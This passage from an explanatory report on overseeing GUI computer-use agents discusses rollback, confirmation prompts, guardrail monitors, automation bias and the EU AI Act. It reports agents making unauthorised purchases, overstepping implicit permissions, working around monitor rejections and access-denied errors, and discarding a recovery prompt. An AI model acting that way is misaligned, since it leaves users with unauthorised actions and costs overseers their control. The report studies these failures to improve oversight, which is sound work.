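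### Sagas

The idea of compensation comes from databases. A database normally treats a group of related changes as one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. It may lock the affected records in the meantime, so a transaction that lasts for hours can keep everyone else waiting. In *Sagas* (1987), the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into shorter ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. The designer also writes a compensating transaction *C*ᵢ to offset each *T*ᵢ. The system then aims for one of two outcomes. Either every step succeeds:

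*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or the saga stops after some step *j* and compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁

For the supplier task, *T*₁ changes the bank details and *T*₂ pays the invoice. If the payment fails, *C*₁ restores the old details and the saga ends with nothing left to undo. If the payment succeeds and the company later finds that the letter was forged, *C*₂ has to recover the money by asking a bank to return it, and the bank may refuse.

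It therefore helps to put the step that is hardest to undo last, after every check that could stop the task. The Hallam Timber task follows this order, but the agent makes the payment seconds after changing the details, which leaves no time for a check.

Another weakness of sagas is that each step takes effect immediately, so other people can act on an unfinished result. Suppose Tom pays a different Hallam Timber invoice after the agent changes the bank details but before anyone changes them back. His payment goes to the fraudster's account, and *C*₁ doesn't recover it.

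A saga's controller needs an accurate record of which steps took effect, and a GUI agent can get this wrong. If the agent mistakes a successful click on Post for a failed one, it may restore the old bank details but leave the payment in place. An agent can't reliably compensate for its actions unless something has verified their results.

### Why restoring a virtual machine is not enough

A virtual machine is a simulated computer whose complete state can be saved and restored. Reintjes and colleagues ran every test in a fresh one and discarded the changes afterwards. This worked well because each task's effects stayed inside the virtual machine.

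In real use, some of an agent's actions change data on systems outside its own machine. Sending an email puts a copy on the recipient's mail server, and making a payment changes the bank's records. The company can restore the agent's machine to an earlier state, but that won't retract the email or return the money.

Restoring the machine can make things worse. If the accounting data are stored on it, the ledger will show invoice 2087 as unpaid again, and the agent may pay it a second time. Anything a clerk has entered since the morning will also be lost. If the data are on a separate server, the restore won't change the wrong entry.

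Restoring a saved copy of the machine is still useful for removing malicious software or clearing a half-finished form. Before restoring it, the company should compare the ledger with the bank statement and list everything already sent.

### TaskVM

Yang and colleagues built TaskVM to help users check and reverse an agent's work. It tracks what the task should change and what should stay the same. Despite its name, it doesn't save or restore a computer's state.

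The user sees three kinds of information side by side. The desired state lists what must become true, such as Hallam Timber having account number 00314417. The preserved state lists what must stay the same, such as Hallam Tiling's bank details. The observed state is what the applications currently show on the screen. The task counts as complete only if

(*S*observed ⊨ *S*desired) and (*S*observed ⊨ *S*preserve)

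where ⊨ means "satisfies". An agent that enters the right details for Hallam Timber but also alters Hallam Tiling's record would fail.

The agent that clicks and types can't mark its own work as complete. A separate call to the model, with no access to that agent's reasoning, reads new screenshots and compares them with the user's lists. It also looks for evidence that the change happened during the task, so a value that was already correct doesn't count as success.

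If the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM goes through the actions that have taken effect and works out which clicks would reverse or offset them. It shows a preview first and marks the effects it can't undo. Users can also pause a task and change its goal. TaskVM then discards any action the agent had proposed under the old goal, but it can't recall one it has already sent.

#### The benchmark

Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two ordinary agents on 36 tasks. One agent acted directly from screenshots, and the other wrote a plan first. A run passed only if it met every condition that applied to its task, judged from data the agents couldn't see.

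| | TaskVM | Direct agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Earlier state restored on request | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Total running time | 19,960 s | 9,010 s | 6,695 s |

TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent and three times as long as the planning agent. That might be acceptable when paying a few suppliers overnight, but not when a clerk is waiting at the screen.

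A lead of three or four tasks is weak evidence that TaskVM is better. In the published per-task results, TaskVM passed six tasks that the direct agent failed, and the direct agent passed three that TaskVM failed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about half the time. Also, three of the six tasks that only TaskVM passed were variants of the same kind of task.

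The rollback result is clearer but less surprising, because the ordinary agents had no rollback command. It shows that a purpose-built command can work in some cases, but TaskVM fully passed only one of the three tasks designed around rollback. All three systems failed every task that involved an irreversible action or was designed to span several applications.

#### How independent is the verifier?

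Every role in TaskVM used the same model, GPT-5.6-sol. Separating the conversations stops the verifier from just accepting the acting agent's explanation, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that both may still make the same mistake. Using a different company's model as the verifier might reduce this risk, though they didn't test that.

The lists can also be wrong from the start. If the system misreads a digit in the supplier's letter, the wrong account number becomes the desired state, and the verifier will confirm that the agent entered it correctly.

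Screens are also incomplete evidence. Yang and colleagues point out that a booking page with a new date doesn't prove that the airline has processed the change. The verifier checks only what the user listed and what it can see, so if nobody thought to list Hallam Tiling, it may never open that record. Comparing exports of the supplier list from before and after the run would catch the change even if nobody had predicted it.

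#### What users thought of it

Yang and colleagues also asked 37 people to supervise an agent with TaskVM and through an ordinary chat window. Both versions replayed recorded runs, so the agent's behaviour was the same in each. On a seven-point scale, participants' average trust was 5.5 with TaskVM and 4.4 with chat, and their sense of control over recovery was 5.6 with TaskVM and 4.6 with chat. Eleven people used rollback in TaskVM, while two did so through chat.

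Their interventions were no more successful. In both versions, 18 of 35 scored interventions had the right result at the end of the task. The extra trust didn't come with better results, which is a concern in an oversight tool because people who trust a system more may check it less. There was weak evidence that TaskVM made people less overconfident in their answers about what the agent had done, but only eight people answered such questions in both versions.

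The success figures are also odd. Eighteen people succeeded only with TaskVM, another 18 only with chat, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one interface had been independent of success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both. How the study assigned or scored the tasks may have affected the result, so the equal totals are poor evidence that the two interfaces work equally well.

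### Staging and delayed commitment

Stopping a mistake before it takes effect is usually easier than compensating for it later. Staging means preparing a change where it has no effect yet, such as in a draft. Delayed commitment means waiting between preparing a change and making it final.

Liu and colleagues' Tactile, which gives agents named targets instead of coordinates, stages risky external actions in four phases: locate, draft, verify and submit. For invoice 2087, the agent would find the invoice, fill in the payment form, check the supplier, amount and account, and only then click Post. This adds little work and would catch some errors, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure how many wrong submissions the four phases prevented.

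A company can add a delay even if its software is old. Many businesses collect payments during the day and send them to the bank in one batch. If the batch goes out at 4 p.m., a clerk or a program can compare the control totals at 3 p.m. and remove a wrong payment before it is sent. The delay effectively makes Post reversible for a few hours. However, suppliers get their money later, and an urgent payment would need a separate route.

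The company could also let the agent practise on a copy of the accounts and inspect the changes before it works on the real ones. This would be a good way to find out what a task affects, but it is less useful as a guarantee of the real result, because the agent chooses its steps again on the real system and may choose differently. Copying the whole test database back instead would overwrite anything other people had entered in the meantime.

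An agent also needs a way to give up safely. Reintjes and colleagues gave their agent a command to stop when the screen was not as expected. When they replaced the experts' instructions with ones a model had written from screen recordings, Opus 4.6 completed 14 tasks correctly instead of 22. But three runs still ended with a wrong result or damage, the same number as before, because most of the extra failures left the data intact.

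Other recent systems offer narrower kinds of recovery, according to Yang and colleagues' comparison. Plover (2026) retries steps within the plan and lets users revise steps the agent hasn't taken yet. In one test, its lead developer stepped in on 26 failed runs and improved 23 of them, though an ordinary user would probably do worse. Orca (2026) can undo changes to web pages inside the user's browser. Neither can undo anything that another organisation's system has already accepted.

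When an agent has a choice of actions, it should use one that can be undone. Chen and colleagues note that two sets of actions can look equally capable but differ greatly in how easily someone can undo them. For example, if the accounting program contains two entries for the supplier Hallam Timber, the agent could mark one as inactive instead of deleting it. If a clerk later finds that the agent picked the wrong entry, the clerk can reactivate it with its payment history intact.

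## When should an agent ask first, and does asking work?

An agent should ask before doing something that is hard to undo or that the user may not have authorised. In OpenAI's tests, telling one model when to ask made it far less likely to make unauthorised transactions, but the same approach helped a newer, more careful model much less. Asking helps only if someone reads the question properly, and the evidence that people do is weak.

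### Five levels of consent

The broadest kind of consent covers a whole application or website. GitHub's Copilot asks before it controls an application, and the user can choose to always allow that application. Users can review or reset these choices, and their organisation can turn the feature off. OpenAI lets a company's administrators restrict GPT-6 Astra to approved websites and desktop applications. These permissions cause few interruptions, but someone who approves an accounting program lets the agent pay suppliers as well as read reports.

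The user can also approve a plan. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, can list the steps it plans to take and the sites it will use, then carry out the steps once the user agrees. A clerk can quickly check a plan to update Hallam Timber's bank details and pay invoice 2087, but the plan won't show that the agent is about to click on Hallam Tiling instead.

In a confirmation, the agent pauses and asks a person to approve one specific action. OpenAI's current guide for developers calls for confirmation of purchases, data transmission, destructive changes and other actions that are hard to reverse. Under that guide, typing sensitive information into a form counts as transmission, even before anyone clicks Submit. Anthropic's documentation advises customers to have a person confirm financial transactions and agreements to terms of service. Google's model can mark an action as needing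 confirmation, and Google's guide requires the customer's program to ask the user before carrying it out.

In supervised operation, a person watches the agent work. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the page. This checked whether the user was present, not whether they were paying attention.

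Finally, the agent can hand control back to the user. OpenAI says the model behind Operator turned to the user for login details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out. Feng and Chen expect even highly autonomous agents to stop at an unexpected login prompt.

For the Hallam Timber task, the levels would work like this:

| Level | What the clerk does | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
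| Application | Allows the agent to use the accounting program | One, before the first task |
| Plan | Approves the change of details and the payment together | One per task |
| Single action | Approves the Yes at step 12 and the Post at step 20 | Two per task |
| Supervision | Watches all twenty-one actions | Continuous |
| Handing back | Clicks Post after the agent has filled in the payment | One per task |

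A company can combine these. It might permanently allow the agent to use the accounting program, let it find and fill in records freely, and require confirmation for each payment.

### Settings that remove the question

An agent may have a confirmation rule and still never ask for approval. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes a "full access" setting that lets OpenAI's agent edit any file and run commands that use the network without approval. OpenAI warns on ChatGPT's settings page that this setting significantly increases the risk of data loss and leaks.

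Developers can also keep the question from reaching the user. OpenAI's API can attach a safety check to an action that looks sensitive, and the customer's program has to acknowledge the check before the action proceeds. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* provides starter code that acknowledges every check automatically, but tells developers to have a person approve each one in live use. If a developer forgets to make this change, the program will acknowledge checks that nobody has seen. One of OpenAI's own samples is safer because it stops when it receives a check.

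### Permission that goes out of date

Permission for one task may not cover the next. OpenAI faced this problem with "dots", the always-on agents it launched in September 2026 for recurring work. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which something changed partway through a task, such as the user withdrawing permission. The agents behaved correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission.

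The agents had more trouble working out the limits for themselves. In another test, an agent did a first task, then several related ones, then a final task, and the limits often changed without anyone saying so. The agent overstepped them in 8.6% of runs with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI rated these violations moderate and found no severe ones.

Permissions for an agent that runs all week should therefore expire. If Priya lets the agent change Hallam Timber's details on Monday, it should have to ask again before changing another supplier's details on Thursday.

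### How often agents ask when they should

OpenAI first tested the model behind Operator without safeguards, on 100 prompts resembling ordinary requests. It made 13 errors. Eight were reversible within a few minutes, but the other five were harder to undo or potentially severe, including an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

OpenAI then trained the model to ask before risky actions and tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories. On average, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. This measure, called recall, doesn't penalize unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

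OpenAI also wrote that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. If the agent asks 92% of the time, a 90% reduction would require users to catch about 98% of the mistakes it shows them (0.90 ÷ 0.92). That seems optimistic for people using an agent to save time.

One of the missed cases soon became public. In February 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. It bought a dozen through Instacart, a grocery delivery service, for $31.43 including fees, without asking him. OpenAI's rules required confirmation before a purchase, and the company acknowledged the failure. The agent had misread a request to compare prices as a request to buy, and it skipped the confirmation that should have caught the mistake.

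Newer models do better, at least in OpenAI's tests. For GPT-6 Astra, the company built workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, each with a safe way to finish. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions telling the agent when to stop and ask. The table gives the rate of each bad outcome:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
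|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent somewhere it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut the older model's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. It helped Astra much less and didn't reduce its data leaks. I suspect that Astra already asks in the obvious cases, and that in most of the others it doesn't recognise that it needs permission. Telling an agent to ask before sharing private data won't help if it doesn't recognise the data as private.

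OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary work. The results also don't show how often the agents asked, and an agent could have avoided some bad outcomes by asking far too much.

OpenAI also compared its models with Anthropic's on a computer-use safety benchmark, with no confirmation policy in place. The rate of misaligned outcomes was 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed and ran this test, and both companies have since released newer models.

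### Why the decision is hard from the screen

The agent, or a program watching it, has to know what a click will do before deciding whether to ask first. Unlike an API request, a click doesn't specify the operation it will trigger.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in a position paper, *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, that a GUI agent may treat "Confirm Delete" the same way as "Next", which they call irreversibility blindness. They don't measure how often this happens, but it is plausible.

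Reading a button's label helps less than one might expect in deciding when to ask. In the Hallam Timber task, "Save" only opens a warning box and "OK" only closes a message, while "Yes" overwrites the old bank details. A rule that flagged "Save" and "OK" but not "Yes" would make the agent ask two unnecessary questions and then let it overwrite the details without asking. The agent could also press the Enter key, which has no label.

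The same button can also have very different consequences. Clicking Post might pay £18 to a supplier the company has used for years, or £18,000 to an account added that morning.

A list of dangerous buttons can still work where the screens are few and familiar. When *InfraMind* (2025), a system for managing industrial facilities, finds a match with a listed hazardous element, it shows a pop-up where the operator can approve or reject the action. But somebody has to maintain the list, and a software update that renames a button could remove its protection without warning.

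Code makes it even harder to identify the dangerous click. OpenAI now recommends that GPT-6 Astra operate the screen by writing short programs, which can combine many clicks and repeat them in a loop. A clerk who approves one of these programs could be approving forty payments. Either the program has to stop and ask for confirmation just before each payment, or the clerk has to see everything the program will do before approving it.

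The screen may also change while the agent waits for an answer. The earlier timing problem involved delays of a few seconds, but a clerk at lunch may take an hour to reply. OpenAI's sample code checks again that the click will land on the permitted control, because the page "may have changed after approval". For a payment, the program should also check that the supplier, account and amount are still the ones the clerk saw.

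### Judging an action before it runs

Several research systems put a second model between the agent and the screen. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built one small enough to run on a phone, so that private screens don't have to be sent to a company's servers. The model receives the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps. It also keeps a short record of what the user has authorised and what the agent has already done.

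The record matters because the evidence may disappear from the screen long before the risky click. In one example, an agent finds the right recipient's phone number in a chat at step 2, selects a different recipient at step 6, and presses Send at step 8 and Confirm at step 9. The current screen shows a normal transfer, but MobileGrail can compare the recipient with the number it recorded and block the agent from step 6 onwards.

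The guardrail is trained to judge separately whether an action is unsafe and whether to step in, which earlier systems treated as a single judgement. An action is unsafe only if it would itself violate the user's authorisation. In this example, that action is pressing Confirm. The guardrail may step in earlier, once the agent does something that isn't explained by the request. If the two judgements were combined, the guardrail would learn to treat ordinary preparation, such as opening a banking app, as unsafe. The researchers treat Send as ambiguous, because it completes the transfer in some apps and opens a confirmation screen in others.

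The test used 210 runs that contained a violation, each paired with a harmless run of the same kind. The trained model stopped 76.2% of the violations, up from 64.5% before training, and its rate of stepping in too early fell from 58.6% to 5.2%. In a separate test with 110 tasks, adding it to an agent cut fully successful attacks from 13 to 3 and raised completed tasks from 48 to 58.

These are good results for such a small model, but it still missed almost a quarter of the violations. It also took a median of 4.7 seconds per judgement on a phone. Over the twenty-one actions of the Hallam Timber task, that would add more than a minute and a half and give the screen more time to change before each click.

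MobileGrail checks whether the user authorised an action, which is different from whether the action is dangerous. If a user asks an agent to delete every email from 2019, the deletion is authorised but hard to undo, so a company may still want the agent to confirm it in case the user meant 2009. The company therefore needs to check both whether the user asked for the action and whether it can be reversed.

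Other systems judge an action by its predicted consequences. *SeerGuard* (2026) uses a model to predict what an action will do before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if it looks risky. *SafePred* (2026) predicts how the screen will change and flags irreversible changes. Prediction could help when a button's label is unclear, if the model has seen similar software. For a twenty-year-old accounting program with unusual conventions, the prediction may be little better than a guess.

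*CORA* (2026) lets the user choose how much harm to tolerate. One model scores each proposed action for risk, and the system sets a threshold intended to keep the harm from allowed actions within the user's limit. If an action scores above the threshold, the system can abort it, ask the user or have the agent think again. A lower limit means more interruptions, but at least the user makes that trade-off. A threshold set on past examples may not keep harm within the limit when the agent starts a new kind of work.

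OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a commercial version of this idea called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. OpenAI reports that Auto-review reduced misaligned outcomes on the computer-use benchmark from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. It did somewhat worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action, which is also when asking a person would be most useful.

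An agent may also try to get around a rejection. In a test that began just after Auto-review had rejected an action, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was an access-denied error or a similar warning in the workplace software, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Other controls, such as a login without permission to post, should therefore make a rejected payment fail even if the agent tries another route.

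### How many questions, and how many matter

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly unnecessary questions, because consequential actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are consequential. The detector catches 9 of the 10, so one goes ahead without a question. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 49. The person sees about 58 prompts, and only 9 of them are for consequential actions.

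More generally, if a share *p* of *N* actions is consequential, and the detector flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then:

prompts = *N* × [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

With *N* = 1,000, *p* = 1% and *r* = 90%, the number of prompts depends mainly on *f*:

| Harmless actions flagged | Prompts | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58 | 15% |
| 1% | 19 | 48% |
| 0.4% | 13 | 69% |

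Ten in 1,000 is plausible. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible. But the share varies with the task. It is two in twenty-one in the Hallam Timber task, so a larger proportion of the prompts would matter there.

A perfect detector wouldn't remove the burden either. If the small company made 400 such payments a week and each needed two confirmations, the clerk would have to answer 800 prompts. At 20 seconds per prompt, that would take about four and a half hours a week. The agent might still save time, but the clerk would be strongly tempted to answer faster.

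### What people do with the questions

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. Users may have been approving prompts without checking them, or they may have checked carefully and found that nearly all the proposed actions were fine. To tell which, we would need to know how many of the bad actions they approved.

Experienced users also choose to be asked less often. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code auto-approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. This can work for code, which a programmer can usually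 restore, but it is riskier for payments because the money may be gone before the user notices a problem.

Both sets of figures come from a coding agent, whose users are often skilled at judging its work. Studies of people overseeing GUI agents are smaller, and their results aren't encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) reports three user studies with a computer-use agent. A redesigned record of the agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but it didn't meaningfully improve their final accuracy. In the TaskVM study, people also trusted the new interface more but didn't intervene successfully more often.

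People may also fall for the same tricks as the agent. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six GUI agents and 39 people on web pages that hid harmful content, for example in fine print. The agents were highly vulnerable, and people also fell for many of the attacks. Asking a user to approve the agent's click won't help much if the user would have missed the fine print too.

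Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a monitoring task a very reliable but imperfect aid. Those participants did worse than participants without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its advice when it was wrong, even though dependable instruments showed otherwise.

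A clerk could make both mistakes with an agent. If the agent changes Hallam Tiling's record without asking, the clerk may assume nothing important has happened. If the agent asks for approval and says the account number matches the letter, the clerk may click Yes without opening the letter.

Approval fatigue is a separate problem that comes from answering too many prompts, so reducing their number should help. Automation bias can affect the clerk's answer to even the first prompt of the day. It may get worse as the agent improves, because the clerk learns that the agent is nearly always right.

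These weaknesses compound. If an agent asks about 90% of wrong payments and the clerk notices half of the errors it asks about, the company stops 45% of wrong payments. Improving the detector so that the agent asked about every wrong payment would raise this only to 50%. Helping the clerk notice 80% of the errors instead of half would raise it to 72%, so a company with a decent detector should probably work on the prompts next.

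### Making approval worth more

#### Fewer prompts

The simplest way to reduce prompts is to let the agent work freely where it can't do much harm. Anthropic found that confining Claude Code to a restricted area of the computer cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. For the accounting agent, the equivalent would be a login that can read records and prepare drafts but can't post anything.

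A model can also answer some of the prompts. Anthropic's automatic mode for Claude Code uses a classifier to decide which actions to block. In the company's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The false-alarm rate is low, but the miss rate would be hard to accept for payments, and 52 cases is a small sample.

Agents can also ask without stopping work. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can ask the user a question in Codex while it continues work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it makes reasonable assumptions about minor matters but waits for an answer on consequential ones. The user could then answer several questions together when they have time.

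Wang and colleagues suggest that agents could learn when to ask from an operator's past answers. But if the operator has approved 200 prompts without reading them, the agent will learn that it doesn't need to ask.

#### Prompts that show the change

A prompt that asks "Allow the agent to click at (412, 630)?" gives the clerk nothing to judge. A better one would show what is about to change:

```
Change supplier bank details?

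Supplier     Hallam Timber
Old account  00-56-78 00298850   last paid 4 November
New account  00-12-34 00314417   never paid before
Source       Letter received 1 December   [open]
Phone check  Not done
```

To guard against forged letters, the company could disable the approval button until somebody has recorded the phone call to the supplier.

A separate program, rather than the agent, should write the prompt and take the supplier's name from the open record. If the agent writes the prompt after opening Hallam Tiling's record by mistake, it may name Hallam Timber, the supplier it was supposed to edit, whereas the program would show Hallam Tiling. An instruction hidden in the letter could also make the agent describe a change misleadingly.

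The evidence for better prompts is indirect. The studies of GUI agents found that better displays made people faster or more confident, but not clearly more accurate. Comparing old and new values side by side is simpler than reviewing a whole run, so a prompt that shows both may work better. A company should still test it with planted errors, as it would its other checks.

#### Spending limits

A spending limit works even when nobody is watching the agent. If Fowler had given Operator a payment card with a $20 limit, the card issuer would have declined the charge for the eggs. The limit has to be outside the agent's control, at the bank or in the payment software, because an agent that misreads a request may also misread its own budget.

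Limits need to cover totals as well as single payments, or an agent could make fifty payments of £900 under a £1,000 limit. They also won't stop a wrong payment of a normal size, such as the £1,840 for invoice 2087 going to a fraudster instead of Hallam Timber. A company could set a separate limit of zero for any account it has never paid before, so that a person always has to approve the first payment.

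#### A second person

Requiring a second person's approval makes sense when a mistake would be expensive and hard to reverse. It helps most if the second person checks the supplier's letter and the invoice without relying on the first person's answer. If Tom sees that Priya has already approved a payment, he may trust her as readily as she trusted the agent.

A second reviewer roughly doubles the reviewing time and adds delays when somebody is away. For the small company, a reasonable compromise would be to have two people review any payment to a new bank account and one person review any other payment. Bank details change rarely, so the extra work would be small.

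| Remedy | Payment of £18,400 instead of £1,840 | Payment to a wrong new account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Helps if the clerk reads the rest more carefully | Same | May remove a prompt that mattered |
| Showing the change | Visible in the prompt | Visible if the clerk compares it with a trusted source | People may still not read it |
| Spending limit | Stops it if the limit is below £18,400 | Stops it only with a special limit for new accounts | Doesn't stop normal-sized mistakes |
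| Second person | A second chance to notice | A second chance to notice | Takes time, and one approver may rely on the other |

For the small company, I would choose the limit on new accounts because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The company could then use a detailed prompt for the few payments that the limit stops.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people responsible must be able to:

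- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

Article 26 also requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

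These duties cover the same systems as the logging rules and start on the same dates, in December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. They would probably apply to the recruitment agent that ranks job applicants, but not to an agent that only pays invoices.

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

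Article 14 also sets no standard for how many errors the overseer must catch. Suppose the recruitment agent asks a manager to approve rejecting 40 applicants. The manager can override the agent, as the article requires. But if the prompt shows only the names and a button, the manager has little basis for doing so and may just click Approve. To oversee the decision effectively, the manager would need to see the applications and have time to read them.

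## When is the screen a better route than an API?

An API is usually the safer route if a company can limit the agent to the operations its task needs. The screen can be safer if some of the application's checks exist only there and the agent keeps using it, but agents with other tools often use those instead. Capable agents now do about equally well by either route when both offer the operations they need, so success rates are no longer enough to decide between them.

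### The case for the screen

A clerk who has used the accounting program for years can follow an agent's work in it without extra training. If the agent opens the wrong supplier's record, the clerk can see the wrong name at the top of the window. Few clerks would spot the same mistake in a list of API requests, especially if the requests identify suppliers only by number.

Clicking also slows an agent down. Suppose changing one supplier's bank details takes a minute on the screen and a fifth of a second through an API. An agent that wrongly set out to change the details of 400 suppliers would finish in 80 seconds through the API, but would need almost seven hours on the screen, so somebody might well stop it before it finished.

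An agent working through the screen is still subject to the program's own checks. At step 12 of the Hallam Timber task, the program asks for confirmation before overwriting the old bank details. It may also reject a sort code with a missing digit, or warn that invoice 2087 already has a payment against it. A developer who expected only people to enter payments may have put some of these checks only in the form, and an API request would then skip them.

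A form also fills in details that an API caller may have to supply. *GUI vs. CLI*, which compared agents using the screen with agents using typed commands, describes command-line agents that gave objects the wrong names or identifiers because they didn't know the interface's defaults. In the supplier task, the payment form copies the amount, £1,840, from the invoice. With the API request in the first section, the agent has to enter the amount itself and could enter £18,400 by mistake.

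Finally, a company can limit an agent to what a human user could see and do. Yang and colleagues built this limit into TaskVM, their system for checking and reversing an agent's work. TaskVM passes text to the model only if a person could see that exact text on the screen. It removes database keys, accessibility labels and the addresses of pages deep inside an application. The agent can change data only through clicks, scrolling and keystrokes. Yang and colleagues argue that hidden identifiers act as backdoors, giving agents privileges that human operators don't have.

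Under this rule, the controls a company already has for its clerks also cover the agent. If a junior clerk's login hides the Pay button, an agent using that login can't pay either. A reviewer with a full set of screenshots can see everything the agent relied on. But the agent can't read accessibility labels, which often name the buttons, so it has more trouble finding them. The logging program could still record those labels without showing them to the model. Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with agents that also worked from screenshots, so their benchmark doesn't measure how much safety the rule adds.

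Warnings don't help if the agent dismisses them. In one task from *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 repeatedly force-quit the office program LibreOffice while editing a presentation. When a prompt appeared to recover the open file, the agent clicked Discard, then confirmed the choice in a second prompt.

### The case for the API

An API can give an agent narrow permissions and keep a structured record of each request and its result. It is also more stable than a screen. Ping Identity describes APIs as predictable and versioned, whereas a small change to a screen can easily break a workflow. Vendors often keep the old version of an API running for a while after changing it, but they seldom keep an old screen layout available.

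API errors are also easier to act on. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the software company ServiceNow, describes two agents trying to order an iPad. The one using the API formatted a request badly and tried some addresses that didn't exist. It changed its approach after each error and eventually placed the order. The one using the browser got confused by a page embedded inside another page and never finished.

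Wu and colleagues, who tested agents on successive releases of desktop programs, built an interface for agents in which each command performs one small operation. Separate commands read data, and error messages help the agent correct itself. A company could let an agent use the reading commands freely and require approval only for commands that change something. Many payment APIs also accept a unique key with each request, so a repeated request doesn't pay the supplier twice, whereas a second click on Post may not have this protection.

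### What can go wrong with an API

Much of this protection disappears if the agent's API key gives access to the whole accounting system. Such a key is easier to set up than a narrow one, but it lets the agent delete suppliers as well as look them up. The API agent that ordered the iPad wrote its own code and found the API addresses it needed by trial and error. Its wrong guesses did no harm, but an agent guessing with a powerful key could find an operation nobody meant it to use.

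The company can prevent this by putting a small program between the agent and the API. The program holds the key and accepts only the two operations the task needs. It might also limit the agent to five changes of bank details a day, which would help with the problem of speed because the agent would have to stop after the fifth.

The missing checks take more work, because the company first has to find out which checks the API lacks. It could use a test copy of the accounts to try paying invoice 2087 twice through the API, or to enter a sort code with a digit missing. If the API accepts a request that the form would refuse, the intermediate program needs its own check.

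### What the experiments compared

Bechard and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment for a company choosing a route. They gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms, including ERPNext, which handles accounts and purchasing. Each model worked in three ways:

- as a web agent, using a browser
- as a terminal agent, writing code that called the platform's API
- as a tool agent, choosing from a ready-made list of API operations through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools.

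The table gives the success rate and the average cost per task.

| Model | Web agent | Terminal agent | Tool agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

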